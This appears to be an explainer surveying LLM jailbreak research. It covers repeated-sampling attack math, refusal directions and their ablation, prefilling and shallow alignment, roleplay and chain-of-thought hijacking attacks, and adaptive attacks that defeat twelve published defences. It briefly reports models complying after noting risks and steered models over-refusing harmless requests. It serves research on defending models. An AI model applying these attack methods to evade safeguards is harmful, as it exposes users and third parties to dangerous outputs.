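If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed 63% of the time. But requests differ in difficulty, so the average chance per attempt isn't enough to predict how many requests will eventually succeed. If half of the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed on only 43% of requests.

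| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Half have a 2% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these two models, and a test with ten barely can. After 1,000 attempts per request, one model has complied with nearly every request at least once, while the other still refuses half of them.

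Real requests differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. When Russinovich and colleagues ran PAIR against GPT-4, a single run succeeded on 40% of tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard, ten runs together would have succeeded on 99% of them, but they succeeded on only 76%. Hughes and colleagues also found that the requests that took the most attempts on one model usually took the most on others.

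The formula assumes that the attempts differ. If an attacker sends an identical prompt to a model that always picks the most probable token, 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes this point about published Best-of-N figures and recommends checking how many distinct answers the attempts produced. The formula also doesn't describe PAIR or TAP well, because they use each failure to improve the next attempt.

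Within these limits, a refusal is weak evidence about what a model will do next, because an attacker can keep sampling until the less probable answer appears. If a model refuses 99.99% of attempts at a request, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Why the measured curves bend

The success rates of Best-of-N rose more slowly than the formula predicts for equally hard requests. Hughes and colleagues found that they roughly followed

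$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so the left side halves each time the number of attempts grows about twelvefold. The researchers could predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how such a curve can arise. For any single request, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But the easy requests succeed early, so the requests that remain after $N$ attempts mostly have a success chance below about $1/N$ per attempt. If the number of requests with very small chances follows a power law, so does the average failure rate. The average falls slowly because requests vary in difficulty, even though each request can have a constant chance of success on every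 attempt.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glassy materials, in which particles sit in traps and occasionally escape over a barrier. Here, escaping stands for a harmful answer. For request $b$ with random change $a$, its probability is

$$p_{b,a} = \min\!\big(1,\ e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\big)$$

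Here $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that depends only on the request, and $\eta_{b,a}$ is an extra barrier that varies with each random change. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. A higher temperature makes the extra barrier easier to cross but does not change $\alpha_b$. Averaging over the random changes gives each request an effective barrier $E_b$ and a success chance of $e^{-E_b}$ per attempt.

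For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A request with an average barrier therefore succeeds on about 1.2% of attempts. A request two standard deviations harder succeeds on about 0.04%, or once in roughly 2,750 attempts.

The barriers roughly follow a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law would require, and the failure rate should fall faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. In Biroli's tests, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. A version of the model fitted on up to 100 random changes predicted failure rates at up to 10,000 better than a power law did. The results of Hughes and colleagues may show the same pattern, since their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

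The test set causes another bend. Once the attack has broken every request except the hardest, the failure rate depends only on that request and falls exponentially. Biroli thinks this explains an exponential phase that other researchers reported in 2026, and shows that the phase starts later when the test set is larger.

The evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. A chatbot user couldn't do this, but a smaller test with altered characters gave similar results. The automated judge was also unreliable. On one model, people confirmed only 14% of the answers it had marked as harmful. The predictions still held with a stricter judge, but the fitted barriers changed, so the barriers don't measure how often people would consider the answers harmful.

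Under the stricter scoring, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer. Some of these may have no chance of success, as in the half-and-half example, or they may only need more attempts, and testing can't fully settle which. If a request fails 10,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

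## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds?

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives harmful answers, but not why it answers instead of refusing. Researchers with white-box access can study this by recording the numbers the model computes as it reads a request, and comparing a plain request with the same request inside a jailbreak. They can also change those numbers and see whether the model still refuses.

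### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token's embedding, a list of a thousand or more numbers, through a few dozen layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the token's list. A multilayer perceptron then processes each list separately and adds the result to it. Researchers call the numbers at each stage activations.

Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, 4,000 numbers can mark a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is like north-east on the map. To find how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, researchers multiply their corresponding numbers and add up the products, written $\hat{r}^\top h$.

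Suppose the cooking assistant's activations lie further along some direction for requests about minestrone and ramen than for those about bread and rice. That direction tracks something the soup requests share, which might be soup, hot liquids, or the refusal the assistant is about to give.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction linked to refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded its activations at the fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. For each layer and token position, they then subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

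$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

This is called a difference of means. Features that vary from one instruction to the next mostly cancel out in the averages, while anything that consistently separates the two sets remains. The researchers kept the candidate that most strongly controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions and called it the refusal direction.

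The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along the refusal direction, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

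Removing the direction barely affected other skills. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points. This is more evidence that safety training makes a model refuse without removing what it knows.

Even with the direction removed, a system prompt could still stop a model from answering many harmful requests. After the removal, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of HarmBench requests. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% without a system prompt, but to only 23% with its usual system prompt, which tells it to be safe.

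Arditi and colleagues also tested one adversarial suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. Harmful instructions produced a strong signal along the refusal direction, even with a random string added. With the adversarial suffix, the signal fell to about the level for harmless instructions. The parts of the attention mechanism that contributed most to the signal now drew mainly on the suffix instead of the request. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes crowd out the request, and links that effect to a weaker refusal signal, though only for one suffix on one small model.

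### One direction or several?

Later work disputes the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, some for safety reasons and others because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. The directions differed, although those for safety refusals resembled one another. Yet steering a model with any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The paper explains this by proposing that all refusals share core features, and that each category adds others that affect the style of the refusal. According to Ifebi and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that could each control refusal.

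These results are consistent with the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, because removing one direction can disable refusal even if that direction is only part of the mechanism.

Refusal doesn't have to depend on so few components. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) fine-tuned four models while gradually switching off the neurons that mattered most for their safety, so that the models had to learn to refuse using other neurons. Removing the refusal direction then had much less effect. The success rates of some other attacks, including attacks that use only prompts, fell by up to about 90%. The paper did not consider attackers who fine-tune the model.

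### Safety in the first few tokens

Where in the answer safety training has its effect also matters. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it changes mainly the probabilities of the first few output tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. For the cooking assistant, let $h_1$ be the first token of a recipe and $h_{>1}$ the rest:

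$$p(\text{recipe} \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that the assistant starts with a compliant first token from 0.9 to 0.01, but leaves the probability that it then completes the recipe at 0.9. A plain request now produces the recipe only 0.9% of the time, so the assistant looks safe. But if an attacker supplies that first token, the assistant completes the recipe 90% of the time.

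To test this on real models, Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained-only versions. They took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers $y$ from a jailbroken model, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token $k$:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

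The safety-trained model and a model with no safety training differed far more in their predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. Further into the answer, they predicted much the same continuation.

Even a model without safety training seems safe if its answer starts with a refusal. The pretrained-only Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of a set of harmful instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that to 2%. Safety training can therefore make a model seem safe just by making such openings more likely. After safety training, Llama 2 began 96% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

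Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, so once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it rarely penalises what the model would write after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds that next-token prediction favours continuing an answer in the way it began, which also concentrates the effect of safety training on the early tokens.

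### Attacks on the opening, and training to recover

The most direct way to exploit shallow alignment is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer in place, Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42% of cases. GCG exploits the same weakness indirectly, by making the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Repeated sampling can exploit it too, because a single first token that doesn't begin a refusal can be enough to start a harmful answer, and each new sample is another chance to draw one.

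The first few tokens of an answer also help explain fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates to its weights the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 88%. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. When they repeated the attack with a training objective that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, the share of harmful answers was only 4.6%.

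To make the safety training deeper, they trained Llama 2 to recover from a bad start. Each example contained a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. Training minimised

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

with $k$ at zero half the time and between 1 and 100 otherwise. For the cooking assistant, an example might begin with "Chop two onions and" and then break off into "Sorry, I can't help with soup". The researchers used 256 such examples, along with ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour.

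| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffix, the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model did about as well as before on tests of general ability. Training aimed at later tokens made all three kinds of attack less effective, which supports the explanation. But GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the model's refusals. DeRTa, which relies on similar training, also did badly against the human testers of Li and colleagues. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, co-author Prateek Mittal calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

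*Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that inserting a short string at any point in an answer, not just in the first few tokens, can change how safe the rest is. How strongly a model's activations matched its refusal directions did not predict how well it resisted these insertions.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. The difference of means between the harmful and harmless instructions therefore can't show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture, as the researchers acknowledged.

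In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They looked at the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it. They chose these positions after noticing that a model could stop refusing a request when they left out the fixed tokens.

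At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests had similar activations whether the model accepted or refused them. At the last fixed token, activations clustered by whether the model would accept or refuse, so accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones. This suggests that the model first represents whether a request is harmful and, a few tokens later, whether it will refuse.

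Another possible explanation is that the activations at the last fixed token still represent harm, and the model misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises this objection and answers it with an experiment.

The researchers needed a question for which "no" would not mean a refusal to help. They described a user's request to the model, such as one for help making a cake, and told it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. The model normally answered "No" for the cake.

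Zhao and colleagues then added each direction in turn. Adding the harmfulness direction, taken from the last token of the instruction, changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards words of refusal whatever the question, while the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

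Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal. Some left the harmfulness signal high, so the model gave the forbidden answer while still representing the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, Latent Guard, a detector built on this signal, caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 18% for the safeguard classifier Llama Guard 3.

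### Different jailbreaks change different signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, just before the model began its answer and again while it was writing. The jailbreaks used DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task.

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
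|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

DAN fits the account of Zhao and colleagues well, since the model still represents the request as harmful but the refusal signal is weak. PAIR changes the request itself, so the low harmfulness reading is unsurprising. The high refusal reading is harder to explain, because PAIR should have failed if the refusal direction alone decided whether the model refuses. With CodeAttack, both readings were close to those for harmless prompts.

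PAIR and CodeAttack had kept the harmfulness signal low at the start, but it rose again during the answer, when the model was processing its own harmful text as well as the disguised request. The refusal signal also returned, but Chua and colleagues think it came too late to change an answer already under way. This internal pattern corresponds to what Qi and colleagues found in the model's outputs.

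Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to make the two signals rise together. Let $c_{\text{harm}}$ and $c_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For harmful requests, the training penalised any value below a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - c_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - c_{\text{ref}})$$

For harmless requests, it penalised any value above zero. The researchers applied the same penalties during the answer to catch jailbreaks that suppress the harmfulness signal in the prompt. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell by more than three quarters on both models, and over-refusal also fell slightly. The tests covered attackers who can only send prompts, not those who can change the weights.

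### What roleplay does to the two signals

The history of DAN did not show which part of a roleplay prompt matters most. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested the parts separately on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote four roleplay prompts, each with a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. On average, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding the persona, the best-known part of DAN, to the other two parts raised it by only 12.

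For the measurements inside the models, the researchers paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They computed the average difference in activations between the two, first for plain requests ($r$) and then inside the roleplay ($\delta$), and measured how much of the original difference was left:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

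A score of 1 means that roleplay left the difference at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remained along the original direction. When the roleplay overcame a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused inside the roleplay, the score at those last tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but much less of that distinction reached the tokens just before the answer.

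To test whether this loss affected the answers, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back just before the answer. In the best settings, the models then refused every request that the roleplay had got them to answer. The researchers chose those settings using the same requests they tested, so 100% is probably too optimistic. They later made similar corrections for single parts of the roleplay and tested them on separate requests. These corrections also restored many refusals, but correcting for the scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points on Llama and 87 on Gemma.

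In Llama 3.1 8B, part of the scenario's effect depended on just three attention heads, small units that work in parallel within a layer's attention. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with the ones they produced without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56 points. The researchers don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, and other models may use different parts.

### Why a prefilled opening works

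We know more about where the failure occurs with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A language model reads from left to right, so those words can't change the activations it has already computed for the request. Whatever it represented about harm in the request is still there, so the failure must occur later.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, measured how strong that representation was by training a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a three-word agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests it then answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones. Three other small models gave similar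 results. The opening was somewhat less effective on larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

Kwon then tried to bring the refusals back by adding the harm signal to different parts of the answer. Adding it to the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to a single token at the start restored 9%. The signal therefore matters most early in the answer, but over more than one token.

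A stronger correction used the full average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied. Adding this difference early in the answer restored refusal for 74% of new requests, while a random change of the same size restored none.

The prefilled words may switch off something that safety training built, or the model may simply be continuing the text, as any language model would. To test this, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the prefilled words. In the safety-trained model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. In the pretrained-only version, which had no safety training to switch off, the share of harmful answers fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other words had almost no effect in either model. The prefilled words therefore work mostly through ordinary text continuation, as *Jailbroken* had proposed from the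 models' behaviour alone. Safety training mainly affects what the model writes once that influence is gone.

Kwon also looked for a single refusal direction. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, so harm could no longer fully explain which requests it refused. The best single direction predicted the outcome with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe using all the activations scored about 0.85. Qwen models of four sizes showed the same pattern, which suggests that the decision is spread over several directions. But in SmolLM2, from another developer, the extra directions did not improve the prediction, and 70 requests are too few to determine how many directions are involved.

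Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests and looked for a direction whose removal stops refusals, while Kwon compared harmful requests with each other and looked for a direction that predicts which ones the model will refuse. A direction can be necessary for refusal in general and still be of little use for predicting refusals in borderline cases.

### What a probe can establish

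A linear probe can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. A probe might just as easily find a request's language, length or last punctuation mark. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes, as Zhao and colleagues did with the question about the cake.

Even then, a signal that is easy to read may be hard to use to control the model. When Kwon added the harm signal only during the answer, refusals under the prefill attack rose to 48% for harmful requests and 12% for harmless ones. Adding it to the request as well raised refusals to 58% and 40%, and the model now treated many harmless requests as harmful.

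Probes also depend on the examples used to train them. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training data, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests from another source. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the reading along the harmfulness direction depended largely on which token ended the instruction. If harmful examples tend to end differently from harmless ones, a difference of means at that token could partly measure punctuation. The paper did not use the direction for comparison.

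Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, and Chua and colleagues also tested their training method at about that size. The leading commercial models are more capable and have had more safety training, so the signals may be arranged differently in them.

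Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so some evidence is available without access to their activations. *Knowing-but-Doing* (2026) reports that models playing malicious characters noted in their reasoning that there were safety risks and complied anyway. The most common pattern was moral justification, in which the reasoning gave a worthy purpose for the harmful act.

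## Why does each patch bring new variants?

Developers usually patch a model by training it further on prompts that got forbidden answers, each paired with a refusal. If users of the cooking assistant had got soup recipes by asking for a play about an old chef, the new training data would contain many such requests, each followed by "Sorry, I can't help with soup".

A patch often stops the attack it targets, as it did with past-tense questions on GPT-3.5. But users posted new versions of DAN within days of each fix, and researchers invented new codes when ready-made ones stopped working.

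### What the new examples leave out

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare this cycle to a game of "whack-a-mole". They explain the problem using adversarial training, the standard way to make image classifiers robust. Its goal is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

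Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right response, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes an attacker can make to $x$ without changing $y$. The inner part finds the change that makes the model $f_\theta$ do worst, and the outer part trains the model on it.

For images, $\mathcal{T}$ can be every pixel change below a certain size. Nobody can write down the equivalent set for jailbreaks. A developer can judge whether one rewording still asks for soup, but can't search all rewordings in advance. In practice, a patch replaces $\mathcal{T}$ with the attacks people have already found.

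A patch leaves out many variants of a jailbreak. If a prompt contains ten phrases, and each has five possible wordings, there are nearly 10 million versions of it, without any change to the story. Most may fail, but an attacker needs only one that works. The developer also has to fix the model's weights before release, and anyone can then test prompts on the finished model, at little or no cost, until one succeeds. Training the model to refuse anything that looks like an attack would cover more versions, but it would also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

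### Training against an attack, and against harmful output

A developer can generate new attacks during training instead of waiting for users to find them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B trained against GCG attacks, with the standard model and with one that uses the paper's own method, circuit breakers.

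| Attack on Mistral 7B | Standard model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP prompts made on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |

R2D2 resisted GCG well but barely resisted PAIR. It also scored 6.0 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.6 for the standard model, although other differences in their training may explain part of that gap.

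Circuit breakers target the harmful answer instead of the prompt. There are endless ways to ask for a soup recipe, but the recipes themselves have a lot in common, and so do the activations that the model computes while writing them. The method changes those activations so that the model can't continue. Let $h$ be the original model's activations and $h'$ those of the model in training. For harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$, training minimises

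$$c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\big\lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\big\rVert$$

The first term pushes the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift the emphasis from disruption to preservation during training. For models that already refused well, the researchers removed the requests from the harmful examples so that the disruption would not depend on how the user had asked. A cooking assistant with circuit breakers might start a minestrone recipe and then produce nonsense.

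On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of the tested attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with related methods, lowered it to 0.8%. The training included none of these attacks.

Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that attacks optimising the input embeddings directly succeeded against circuit breakers less than 16% of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) raised this to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. Chatbot users can't edit embeddings, and Schwinn accepts that the result might not carry over to ordinary prompts. But human testers and Best-of-N later got past circuit breakers on about half of requests or more, using ordinary text. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that people publicly broke circuit breakers within hours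 of their release.

### Teaching the model the policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced with o1, is meant to teach the model the safety rules themselves instead of relying only on examples. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model prompts, with the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. Another model, also given the policy, filters out the poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model has to learn to recall the policy. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, again with a judge model that is given the policy.

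In earlier methods, developers used written rules only to label or score answers. If a model learns to identify what the user wants and check it against a rule, such as a ban on soup recipes, it is more likely to handle wording it has never seen. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed these results but pointed out that people had designed the jailbreaks for models without this training. He expected new jailbreaks aimed at the reasoning.

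### Does more time to reason help?

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning better protects a model against attacks. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, and did no extra training against the attacks.

Some of the tasks had clear right answers. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, where the attacker could put text meant to make it answer 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same usually happened when the researchers hid instructions in web pages. More reasoning also made the models more resistant to 35 published jailbreaks.

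When an attacking model could rewrite harmful requests freely, it usually needed only a few attempts to get an answer that the judge counted as harmful, however long the target reasoned. The researchers attributed this to unclear rules, since the attacker typically removed any sign of bad intent and asked for information that also has legitimate uses. Many-shot attacks reworded in the past tense worked up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% in the present tense, and more reasoning didn't help there either. The cooking assistant might work out by reasoning that a coded message asks for minestrone, but to decide whether a question about how long to simmer beans in stock is about soup, it needs a clearer definition of soup rather than more time to reason.

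Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest, so more reasoning made attacks harder but did not stop them.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already fairly robust, for example because their training included attacked data. Reasoning therefore seems to supplement ordinary patches rather than replace them.

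### Attacks on the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues themselves found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to attack. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Kuo and colleagues (2025) instead attacked the content of the reasoning by altering copies of models' safety reasoning and putting them back into the prompt. Refusal rates on several reasoning models, including o1 and o3, fell from 98% to below 2%.

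*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that hides a forbidden request in a long, harmless puzzle. An attacking model writes the puzzle and revises it if the target refuses. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini and 94% on Claude Sonnet 4. When the same researchers tested their own version of an attack by Kuo and colleagues, it succeeded 60%, 65% and 11% of the time on these models, respectively, which suggests that developers had partly fixed the weakness it exploits.

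To find out why the puzzles worked, they measured the refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. The longer the model reasoned about the puzzle, the weaker the refusal signal became for harmful requests, while the signal for harmless requests hardly changed. The model also paid less attention to the harmful words. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI results, because a model reasoning about a puzzle isn't checking the request against a policy. On GPT-5 mini, the attack worked on 72% of 50 requests at the minimal reasoning setting and 68% at the high one, a difference too small to mean much.

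Long reasoning also gives an attacker more text to target. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that more reasoning makes small open models more robust, but only while the reasoning stays hidden. If it is accessible, more reasoning consistently makes them less robust. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* (2026) describes an attack that puts harmful content into the reasoning and leaves the final answer unchanged, so a developer who checks only final answers would miss it. The attack's average success rate on commercial models was 83.6%.

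### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Circuit breakers and deliberative alignment both did well against existing attacks but worse against attacks designed to defeat them. To see how common this is, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

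Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model's training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel tests whether suspicious text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions.

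All the attacks repeat a simple loop: propose some prompts, score the results, keep the best and use them to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack, based on GCG, which they used only on RPO.
- A reinforcement learning attack, in which a model with no safety training wrote prompts, saw the responses and scores, and had its weights updated to favour what worked.
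- A search attack, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries.
- An online contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested only RPO and circuit breakers on jailbreaks. An attack trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. The other ten tests used prompt injection, where the attacker's text comes from a third party. StruQ failed in every case. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. With Data Sentinel, the attacker could redirect the model to a different task about as well as with no defence.

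The table shows the prompt injection results for the remaining defences, each protecting an AI agent that handles email, travel bookings and similar tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
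| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

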